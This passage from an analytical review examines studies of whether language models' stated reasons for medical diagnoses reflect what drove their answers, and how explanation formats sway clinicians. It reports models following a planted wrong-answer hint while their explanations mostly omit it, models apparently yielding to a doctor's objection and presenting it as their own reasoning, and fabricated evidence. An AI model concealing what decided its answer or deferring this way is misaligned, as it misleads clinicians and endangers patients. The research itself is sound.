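If the deletion runs involved the same amount of randomness as the repeat runs, deleting a cited concept changed OpenBioLLM's answer about as often as repeating the question would have. For DeepSeek-R1, deletion clearly had an effect. A model's incorrect answers are probably less stable than its correct ones, so they would change more often whatever was deleted, and would get higher scores even if their explanations were no more faithful. Consistency and score were negatively correlated (−0.47). Bolla and colleagues take this as a warning that consistent answers can hide poor reasoning. That may be true,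 but an answer that varies when the question is repeated will also vary when words are deleted. Subtracting the rate at which answers changed with nothing deleted would have helped to separate the two explanations.

They also report that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. Overlap was similarly low, at 3% to 13%, when the same model answered the same question twice, so the 8.8% is less alarming than it looks. The comparison probably counts "heart abnormalities" and "single great vessel" as different concepts.

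### When several findings each suffice

Redundant evidence lowers the deletion score, which makes it a more serious objection to reading 23.3% as a measure of faithfulness than randomness, which raises the score.

Suppose a rule diagnoses pneumonia whenever a patient has at least two of five findings: fever, cough, crackles in the chest, a high white cell count and a shadow on the X-ray. One patient has all five, and a completely faithful explanation lists them all. But deleting any one finding leaves four, so the diagnosis stands and the explanation scores 0/5. A second patient has only fever and a cough, and the explanation lists both. Deleting either one changes the diagnosis, so this equally faithful explanation scores 2/2. Shapley values would handle the first patient better, because they would give each finding a fifth of the credit for the result.

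Exam questions often give several clues to the same answer, so a single edit may rarely change which answer is right. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*. They edited medical questions by, for example, turning "mild" into "severe", reversing a symptom, swapping the patient's sex or dropping a sentence. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and in 98.5% of them both thought the original answer was still right or at least defensible. A competent model should then rarely change its answer, so it would be expected to have a low deletion score. This evidence is indirect because the edits did not target the findings that a model had cited. The clinicians also often disagreed about which questions had become ambiguous.

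Redundancy could also explain the correctness paradox. Easy questions may be easy partly because many clues point to the same answer. Models would then get them right, and deleting any one clue would make little difference. MiniMax's scores of 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones are consistent with this, but Bolla and colleagues had only 23 hard questions.

Memorisation could also explain this result. MedQA is public, so a model may have memorised the question during training and would then give the same answer whichever finding was deleted. Deleting all the cited findings together would help to distinguish the two explanations, because the pneumonia rule would stop diagnosing pneumonia, while a model that had memorised the answer would probably still give it. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that deletion can leave redundant clues in place, and they list multiple deletions as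 future work. Their result supports the claim that most cited concepts were not individually necessary, but it does not justify calling those concepts "cited-but-unused".

Redundancy can explain why a cited finding has little effect, but not why an explanation omits a finding with a large effect, such as the cheerleader's mental status. Omissions of this kind are therefore better evidence of an unfaithful explanation than cited findings that have little effect.

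The main result of Xu and colleagues has a similar weakness. In 72.9% of cases across eleven models, the written reasoning did not mention the edit and the answer did not change, which they call decoupling. But if changing a patient's age does not affect the answer, leaving her age out of the explanation is correct, and would count as faithful under the measure used by Matton and colleagues. Explanations that contradict the question are clearer failures. For example, when Xu and colleagues changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B's written reasoning was still about the acute form.

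### Hidden quotations and planted hints

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, on 100 MedQA questions. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps, each supported by an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with a redaction mark and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the redactions changed the answer. The redundancy objection applies to this result too, and the researchers call their figure a lower bound because they never redacted two quotations at once.

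Their claim that removing steps improved predictions more often than it harmed them, which would be strange if the steps mattered, comes from comparing two rates with very different denominators. ChatGPT got 92 questions right and 8 wrong. The reported figures imply that removing steps spoiled about 5% of the right answers and corrected about 33% of the wrong ones. That is between four and five questions lost and between two and three gained, so removing steps did more harm than good. Accuracy fell slightly for all three models, by 1 to 5 points.

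Their other experiment is much stronger evidence. They added a line to each question saying that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. Redundancy can't account for the omissions, because the hint had a very large effect on the answers. A doctor reading an explanation that left out the hint would have seen a clinical argument for an answer that came from the added line.

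Subtler cues had little effect, so a model can pass one test of this kind and fail another. When the three worked examples before a question all had B as the right answer, the models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time.

All these experiments change a model's input text and observe its output. Researchers could instead alter the numbers inside the network that represent a finding, such as low blood pressure, while the model processes the question. If the answer changed, they would know that the model had been using that representation. They could also check whether the answer was already fixed before the model wrote any reasons. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026), a review revised in October, found no clinical work that tests internal representations causally, although such work exists outside medicine.

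The review could have missed one, because a single reviewer screened the sources and the search was not exhaustive. Jiang and colleagues say they found only one clinical study that tests explanations by removal, by Afolabi and colleagues, but Matton and colleagues had removed concepts from medical questions a year earlier. Jiang and colleagues do acknowledge the problem of redundancy, noting that hiding one step can't show whether the step is unnecessary or the remaining text repeats it.

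### Predicting the model from its reasons

The evidence in favor of self-explanations comes from the prediction test described in the opening section. That test measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar case, whereas a deletion score measures whether each cited finding was necessary. In February 2026, Mayne and colleagues reported that explanations removed 11% to 37% of the observers' prediction errors.

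The researchers took 1,000 pairs of similar cases from each of seven datasets. Three datasets were clinical, covering heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer, and the other four covered subjects such as income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. In a clinical pair, two men with chest pain and normal cholesterol might differ only in age and blood pressure. Five language models acted as observers, and the explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

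The study does cover clinical tasks, and the gain was highest on the diabetes data, where it averaged 42.8%. But these tasks use short descriptions of a few table entries and require only a yes-or-no answer. The study did not test exam questions, which contain more clues, or patients' notes, which contain far more.

The test avoids part of the redundancy problem. Suppose a model gives the explanation "I diagnose pneumonia when at least two of these are present." For a patient with all five findings, this explanation scores 0/5 on deletion because removing any one finding leaves the diagnosis unchanged, but it would let an observer predict the model's answer correctly in every case. The test also uses real patients instead of questions with findings removed.

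Most of the gain remains when a different model writes the explanation. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across five families, self-explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 points, so another model's explanation provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. This could mean that the models use similar criteria, so that one model's reasons may also be true of another. Or the observers may mostly benefit from a sensible argument about heart disease, whoever wrote it. Mayne and colleagues stress the remaining advantage of self-explanations as evidence that models have some access to their own workings, which seems reasonable, though the advantage is small.

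The errors also depended on how the two patients differed. On the breast cancer data, an explanation was 1.83 times as likely to mislead every observer when the second patient differed from the first in whether she had received radiotherapy. Differences in tumour grade, the most influential feature, did not raise this risk. A doctor who saw only an average gain would not know to be more careful when patients differ in radiotherapy.

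Part of the shortfall comes from randomness in the models' answers. For Qwen3-32B, one of the tested models, even an observer who knew the model's most likely answer to every question could have reached a gain of only 77.8%. Its explanations achieved a gain of 35.6%, so most of the shortfall has some other cause.

The positive and negative findings are compatible, because an explanation can contain real information about how a model handles heart disease and still omit that a hint decided the answer. The commercial models in Mayne and colleagues' study, such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, are newer than those in the other studies, although their makers have since released newer ones.

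### When a clinician objects to a reason

If the doctor treating the cheerleader replies that the vital signs should not count, because they could simply reflect dehydration, her objection becomes part of the text the model works from. It does not change the model's weights, so another doctor who asks about a similar patient will get the same model as before. In the first doctor's conversation, the model may change its answer, its stated reason, both or neither.

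None of these studies tested this directly, but several came close. Xu and colleagues cut, deleted, reordered or altered steps in a model's written reasoning, then had it continue to an answer. The median change in accuracy across 14 models was about zero, and 11 models stayed within 1.6 points. For the typical open model, accuracy was almost the same whether it was asked for reasoning or for the answer alone. Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative" because it doesn't drive the answer. They call reasoning unfaithful only if it also misdescribes what does drive the answer.

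So if the doctor strikes out a reason and changes nothing else, the answer will probably stay the same. This conclusion is tentative because the question stayed in view throughout, which let the model work out the answer again. Changes in individual answers could also have cancelled out in the average. And 11 of the models were fairly small, so the result may not hold for larger ones that write much longer reasoning.

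The hint experiment suggests that an objection that names or implies another answer would have a very different effect. The models usually adopted the suggested option, even though it was wrong. A hint planted in a question differs somewhat from a doctor's reply to a finished answer, but the result gives good reason to suspect that a model may give in to the doctor without having improved. Its new explanation might then present the doctor's view as its own clinical reasoning.

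General instructions may not help much either. When Matton and colleagues told models to avoid stereotypes on a separate test of social bias, the models' explanations became no more faithful, and in some cases less faithful.

Developers can change a model's reasons more thoroughly by retraining it. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a medical model whose training rewards faithful use of evidence. Without those rewards, its fabrication rate rose from 4.7% to 28.5%, while its accuracy fell only from 75.1% to 74.8%. A doctor could not have detected the increase in fabrication from the model's accuracy.

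The doctor could instead ask what would change the answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) tested this on the same six models with the same 150 questions. Each model had to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make another option correct, then answer the changed case. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) worked, although MedGemma's success rate was 63.3%. In one success, MedGemma doubled a patient's weight, which doubled the right dose of heparin. In one failure, GPT-4o-mini changed a man with bowel disease into a woman and then gave the same answer as before. The researchers used the first alternative option as the target, and there may be no small change that makes that option correct. They also relied on language models to judge whether the changes were plausible. Even so, a doctor who gets such a reply should make the change and ask again.

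Matton and colleagues' two measures could show what an objection really does. A researcher would run the cheerleader's case 50 times before the doctor's objection and 50 times after it, with and without the vital signs. The results might look like this (the first row uses Claude's figures, and the others are invented):

| | Explanations that cite vital signs | Effect of removing them | Most common answer |
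|---|---|---|---|
| Before the objection | 100% | 0.07 | Therapy |
| Neither changes | 100% | 0.07 | Therapy |
| Only the reason changes | 0% | 0.07 | Therapy |
| The model stops using them | 0% | 0.00 | Therapy |
| The model gives in | 0% | 0.07 | Whatever the doctor seems to prefer |

The third and fourth rows would look the same to the doctor, who sees one answer and one explanation. In the third row, her objection has changed only the explanation, as happened when urea replaced the hour of a blood test in the explanation for the woman with pneumonia.

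The researcher should also test the model with bad objections, such as telling it to ignore the patient's refusal to eat. If the model drops a good reason as readily as a poor one, it is only deferring to the doctor, and its agreement should not reassure her.

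## How the form of an explanation changes clinicians' decisions

Doctors often can't tell whether a model's stated reasons are faithful, but they still have to decide what to do with its prediction. The same prediction can appear alone or with a heat map, pictures of similar cases or a paragraph of text. The choice of display may change what a doctor does.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments on skin disease. The lead author is not the Xu who studied decorative reasoning. *Nature Medicine* published the paper in August 2026.

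### Four displays of the same diagnosis

In one experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or an ordinary mole. In the other, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing in up to three possible diseases for each of 12 photographs. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on 10 of the 12 for lay people and about 9.5 for physicians.

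They randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays:

- the prediction alone, with the model's confidence
- the prediction with a Grad-CAM heat map
- the prediction with three similar photographs from the training data
- the prediction with a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images

A separate network made the diagnosis, and the researchers sent it to GPT-4V to explain. GPT-4V therefore wrote its explanations without access to the network's reasons, and the language model's explanations in the eICU study had the same limitation. If the network had based its diagnosis on a pen mark on the skin, GPT-4V would probably still have written about borders and colours.

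The similar photographs were more closely linked to the network, because they were chosen using its internal measure of similarity. But they all had the diagnosis it had predicted. If the network mistook a mole for a melanoma, the mole would appear next to three melanomas, even if the most similar photographs in the training data were of moles.

For lay people, accuracy changed by the following number of percentage points:

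| | Correct advice | Wrong advice | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped most when the model was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, as we would expect if explanations made people follow the model more often without helping them notice its mistakes. The written explanations had the best overall results only because the model was right five times out of six. Compared with the prediction alone, they added 4.8 points when the advice was correct and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If people followed a worse model just as readily, the written explanations would do more harm than good once the model's accuracy fell below about 58%.

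The extra harm from text is less certain than the table suggests. After adjusting for differences between participants, Xu and colleagues estimated it at 4.8 points (95% interval 0.3 to 9.3), and each participant saw only two wrong predictions.

The written explanations rarely described a sign of disease that was absent, but more often overstated an ambiguous one. For example, when the network called an unusual mole a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Three dermatologists rated the quality of all the explanations. Lay people followed poor written explanations more readily than poor heat maps or poorly matched photographs. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone.

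Doctors may also be swayed by persuasive text. In *Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023), three doctors evaluated a language model's explanations of diagnoses. The explanations made them significantly more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although between 5% and 30% of the explanations contained potential errors.

### Did the physicians resist wrong advice?

Without help, the physicians' first answer was right for only 11.5% of the photographs. Advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. About four-fifths of the advice was correct and wrong advice made almost no difference, so the gain on correctly advised cases must have been about 27 points.

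The study doesn't show that written explanations reduced physicians' accuracy compared with the prediction alone. In the preprint, physicians' average gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with written explanations. The interval for the difference runs from 20.7 points worse with written explanations to 4.4 points better, so the difference could easily be chance. Zewe, in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, says that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone, which is true of the averages. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same two figures from the published version and adds that the difference is not significant.

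Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes medical expertise as a "firewall", but its experiment included few decisions that could show whether physicians resisted wrong advice. Wrong advice can only lower physicians' accuracy on cases they would otherwise have got right. Only about half of the physicians gave an answer before seeing the advice. If they were right on 11.5% of the two or three cases where the model was wrong, wrong advice could have replaced a correct first answer in only about 20 decisions, or about five for each display.

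The physicians also left much of the model's correct advice unused. With the model's help, their first answer was right about 33% of the time, although the model was right about 79% of the time. Counting all three of their answers, they were right about 60% of the time, so they often listed the model's diagnosis without putting it first. Someone who is slow to accept any advice will also resist wrong advice, without necessarily recognising that it is wrong.

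The best evidence that experience protects clinicians comes from 320 medical students who did the same task. The students relied on the model more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they never answered correctly when the model was wrong, and found more of them among the students.

This count is a poor measure of deference in the physicians' task. A physician who ignored the model and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance (0.885²) of getting two such cases wrong and being counted as deferential. The measure also makes less skilled people look more deferential. Xu and colleagues report that participants counted as deferential were less accurate before they saw any advice, and conclude that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. That may well be true, but a similar pattern would appear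 even if nobody had deferred to the model.

Written explanations seemed to help physicians judge whether their own answers were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with text and 0.08 without advice. This could be valuable in practice, since a physician who knows she is unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist. When the model was wrong, the text seemed to make lay people worse at judging their own answers.

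### Advice before or after the doctor's own judgment

Some participants gave their own answer first and then saw the advice. Others saw the advice immediately and later reconsidered each case with the advice hidden. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either experiment.

Showing the advice first increased the share of deferential participants. For lay people, the increase averaged 8.4 percentage points and was not significant after adjustment. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, for those who read written explanations. But the study divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of display and order, or about 19 in each, so 19 points is roughly four people. These results are weak evidence for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's, although the idea is sensible and Xu and colleagues call the results "clear evidence"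 for it.

### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found a much larger benefit from written reasons. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. A control group worked without a model. The other groups received GPT-4's output in one of three formats:

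- a short answer with little or no explanation
- a list of five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a brief justification
- a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning

| | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no model | GPT-4's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 75% |
| Five diagnoses | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 65% (80% if any of the five counts) |
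| Step by step | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 80% |

The 12.2 points combine the benefit of having GPT-4's diagnosis with any benefit of its reasons. A fairer comparison is with the short answer, which the step-by-step format beat by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2). But GPT-4 produced each format from a separate prompt and did not always give the same diagnosis. Its advice was correct for 16 of the 20 patients in the step-by-step format and 15 in the short-answer format, and that one extra correct diagnosis could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points.

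Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from the effect of correct advice. When they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step format still did better. They also looked only at patients for whom all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. For these patients, accuracy was 77.6% without a model, 89.6% with the short answer, 95.8% with five diagnoses and 94.0% with step-by-step reasons, and the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. They point out that this restriction excludes the patients for whom the format could matter most, which is a fair objection, but it also excludes those for whom one group had better advice.

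They believe step-by-step reasons worked because radiologists could check them and catch GPT-4's mistakes. The next table gives the share of cases where the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's.

| | Diagnosis and explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3–80.0% |
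| Step by step | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

(The ranges cover wrong diagnoses with right and wrong explanations. Even the short answers often contained some explanation, though it might only paraphrase the case.)

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasons as with the short answer, so the reasons did not clearly help them catch mistakes. The list of five diagnoses looks harmful by this measure. Radiologists also followed a correct diagnosis slightly more often when the reasons for it were wrong, which is hard to explain if they were checking the reasoning carefully. None of these comparisons is precise, because GPT-4 was wrong about different patients in each format, and about only four in the step-by-step format.

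These explanations came from the model that made the diagnosis, unlike the text in the dermatology study, but they may still be unfaithful. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups, so the radiologists' review did not improve on the model's accuracy.

Spitzer and colleagues also draw the opposite conclusion about timing. They cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. Both recommendations could be right for different doctors, because a doctor who is usually right has more to lose from early advice than one who gets nine cases in ten wrong.

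### Acceptance, trust and preference

Other studies measure what clinicians think of an explanation rather than whether it improves their decisions. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) recruited 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made decisions about written patient cases before and after receiving advice, which was either a result alone, a result with a SHAP plot, or a result with a clinical explanation. Clinicians accepted the advice most when it came with the clinical explanation, and those who accepted it more also tended to report more trust and satisfaction.

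This result is useful for a hospital whose staff ignore good advice, but higher acceptance is an improvement only if the advice is right. The lay people in the dermatology experiment also accepted advice most readily when it came with fluent text. Replacing a SHAP plot with a clinical explanation leaves the prediction unchanged, so it can lead clinicians to act on bad predictions more often.

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, compared three types of explanation with 39 nurses and physicians. They used a neural network that predicts whether a patient on a general ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. For each of five patients, clinicians saw:

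- an attribution from integrated gradients
- a counterfactual, which replaced some of the patient's measurements with another patient's until the predicted risk fell below a threshold
- a rule from a method called Anchors, which lists conditions that are enough to keep the predicted risk high whatever the other measurements are

One rule, for example, required a lactate above 1.4, a breathing rate above 20, a heart rate above 92 and the use of supplemental oxygen. After each explanation, the clinicians rated several statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). They also ranked the five features they thought best indicated the patient's risk, and could change that ranking after each explanation.

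| Average | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the model | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Brown and colleagues recommend attributions as the main type of explanation. The comparison was slightly uneven, because the attribution display showed every feature that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule, plus any others among its own top five. This could have increased both clinicians' understanding and the number of changes they made.

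It is also unclear whether the changes were improvements. The clinicians ranked features by importance for the patient's condition, so a clinician who moved oxygen up her list because the model relies on it may have mistaken an attribution for a fact about the disease. Both the model and an expert considered all five patients high-risk, so the study couldn't show whether any explanation would make clinicians trust a wrong prediction.

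*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) reports interviews in which 15 heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff in Germany compared SHAP, counterfactuals and Anchors. Most preferred SHAP for its graphics and found Anchors too superficial. This agrees with Brown and colleagues' ratings, but both are evidence about preferences, which did not reliably match performance in TalkToModel's earlier user study.

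### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Participants | Quality of advice | Outcome | Format that did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 623 lay people | Right 83% of the time | Accuracy | Text if the advice was right, prediction alone if it was wrong |
| Xu and colleagues | 153 primary care physicians | Right about 79% of the time | Accuracy | No clear winner |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists | Right 65–80% of the time, depending on format | Accuracy | Step by step |
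| *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* | 63 surgeons and physicians | Not part of the outcome | Acceptance | Clinical explanation |
| Brown and colleagues | 39 nurses and physicians | No clearly wrong predictions | Ratings and changes of ranking | Attribution |

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies measuring different outcomes. A clinical explanation can increase acceptance, and an attribution can receive higher ratings than a rule, without either improving decisions.

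The results for physicians and radiologists are harder to reconcile because both studies measured accuracy, but the tasks differed. Radiologists had a description of each patient, so they could check a step of reasoning against the patient's symptoms. The primary care physicians had only a photograph. Radiologists also worked in their own specialty, while the physicians mostly failed at the task without help. The quality of the advice varied with its format in the radiology study but not in the dermatology study, which makes the dermatology study the cleaner test of format.

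But the two results may not conflict. Compared with a prediction that had little or no explanation, written reasons changed physicians' accuracy by somewhere between −20.7 and +4.4 points, and radiologists' accuracy by somewhere between +0.3 and +14.2 points. A true benefit of 2 points would fit both intervals.

### Differences between clinicians

An explanation can make some clinicians less accurate even when average accuracy rises. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with a model's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. Accuracy rose for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

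The quarter of dermatologists who did worse with explanations may have done so by chance. A dermatologist who reads two sets of images will score slightly differently on them even if nothing else changes, so if explanations had no effect on anyone, roughly equal numbers would improve and get worse. The actual split, with 34 improving and 20 getting worse, is somewhat better than that, but it doesn't show which of the 20 would get worse again. To find out, researchers would have to test the same dermatologists several times with and without explanations. If some consistently did worse with explanations, a hospital could let them turn the explanations off.

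### What researchers count as success

*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) covers 31 studies in which people evaluated explanations of clinical decision support. More than 80% of the studies used post-hoc methods such as SHAP and Grad-CAM, and the typical study had fewer than 25 clinicians. Explanations generally increased trust and confidence, but often took more mental effort and did not match how clinicians reason.

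*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* calls the evidence from 51 imaging studies "methodologically fragile". It finds that heat maps and other attributions improve clinicians' perceptions more clearly than their decisions. Explanations that use similar cases or named concepts look more promising, but only in several of the studies. Many studies don't consult clinicians about the explanations. This review excluded 90 papers because no health professional had evaluated them, and Haas and colleagues cite another review, of 213 cardiac studies, in which only 11% relied on clinicians' feedback.

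*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda et al., 2024) reports the typical finding that explanations increased dermatologists' trust and confidence. Greater trust is good if it is warranted, but a trust rating can't show whether it is.

Appropriate reliance needs two separate measures, which researchers can calculate if clinicians record an answer before and after seeing the advice:

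useful switching = wrong first answers changed to a correct prediction / all wrong first answers where the model was right

justified resistance = correct first answers kept against a wrong prediction / all correct first answers where the model was wrong

Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients and is right about 70 of them before any advice. The model is right about 80, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. She is then wrong about 24 patients for whom the model is right, and right about 14 for whom it is wrong. The table compares two imaginary explanations:

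| | Persuasive explanation | Selective explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Useful switching | 12 of 24 (50%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Justified resistance | 7 of 14 (50%) | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| Final accuracy if the model is right 80% of the time | 75% | 75% |
| Final accuracy if the model is right 60% of the time | 65% | 72.5% |

In a study that reported only accuracy, the two explanations would look equally good with the better model. With the worse model, which could be the same model at a new hospital, the persuasive explanation makes the doctor less accurate than she was alone. On a trust questionnaire, doctors might well rate the persuasive explanation higher in both cases.

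### A trial that varies only faithfulness

None of the experiments in this section tested whether faithfulness affects decisions. The dermatology study came closest, because it kept the predictions the same across displays. But the written explanations differed from the heat maps both in form and in their connection to the network. The dermatologists who rated the written explanations judged whether they fitted the photograph, not the network. The trial with deliberately biased models varied the quality of the predictions and the presence of a heat map, but not the map's faithfulness.

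A better trial would give every clinician the same patients, the same predictions and the same type of explanation, and change only whether the explanation was true of the model. It could use a GAM, for which the true explanation is known. For the imaginary asthmatic patient with pneumonia, whose predicted risk was 6.9%, the two largest influences were asthma, which lowered the risk, and age, which raised it. The trial could work as follows:

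1. Clinicians read the case and record whether they would admit the patient.
2. All of them see the predicted risk of 6.9%. One group sees nothing else.
3. A second group sees the true list of asthma and age.
4. A third group sees an edited list, where the absence of cancer replaces asthma.
5. Everyone makes a final decision, and the researchers calculate useful switching and justified resistance for each group.

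The true list looks odd, which gives doctors a reason to distrust the prediction, and the edited list hides that reason. The trial should also include patients whose two lists other clinicians have rated in advance as equally sensible. Otherwise the researchers could not tell whether faithfulness mattered by itself or only when it exposed an odd reason. And it should include correct predictions with odd reasons, since a faithful explanation could also make doctors reject good advice.

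Such a trial would need far more clinicians than the field's usual 25. Suppose the rate of justified resistance is 50% with the edited list and 65% with the true list. Detecting that difference with 80% power requires about 166 relevant decisions per group. If each clinician sees six wrong predictions and is initially right on about 70% of those cases, she supplies about four such decisions. Each group would then need 40 clinicians, or about 65 after allowing for a correlation of 0.2 between one person's decisions. The three groups would need nearly 200 clinicians, less than half the number in the trial with biased models.

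The result would also help settle part of the dispute over post-hoc explanations, whose defenders argue that an explanation can improve how people rely on a model without replicating the model's reasoning. If clinicians did just as well with the edited list, faithfulness would matter mainly to people who audit and repair models. If they accepted more wrong predictions with it, editing an explanation to please doctors would put patients at risk.
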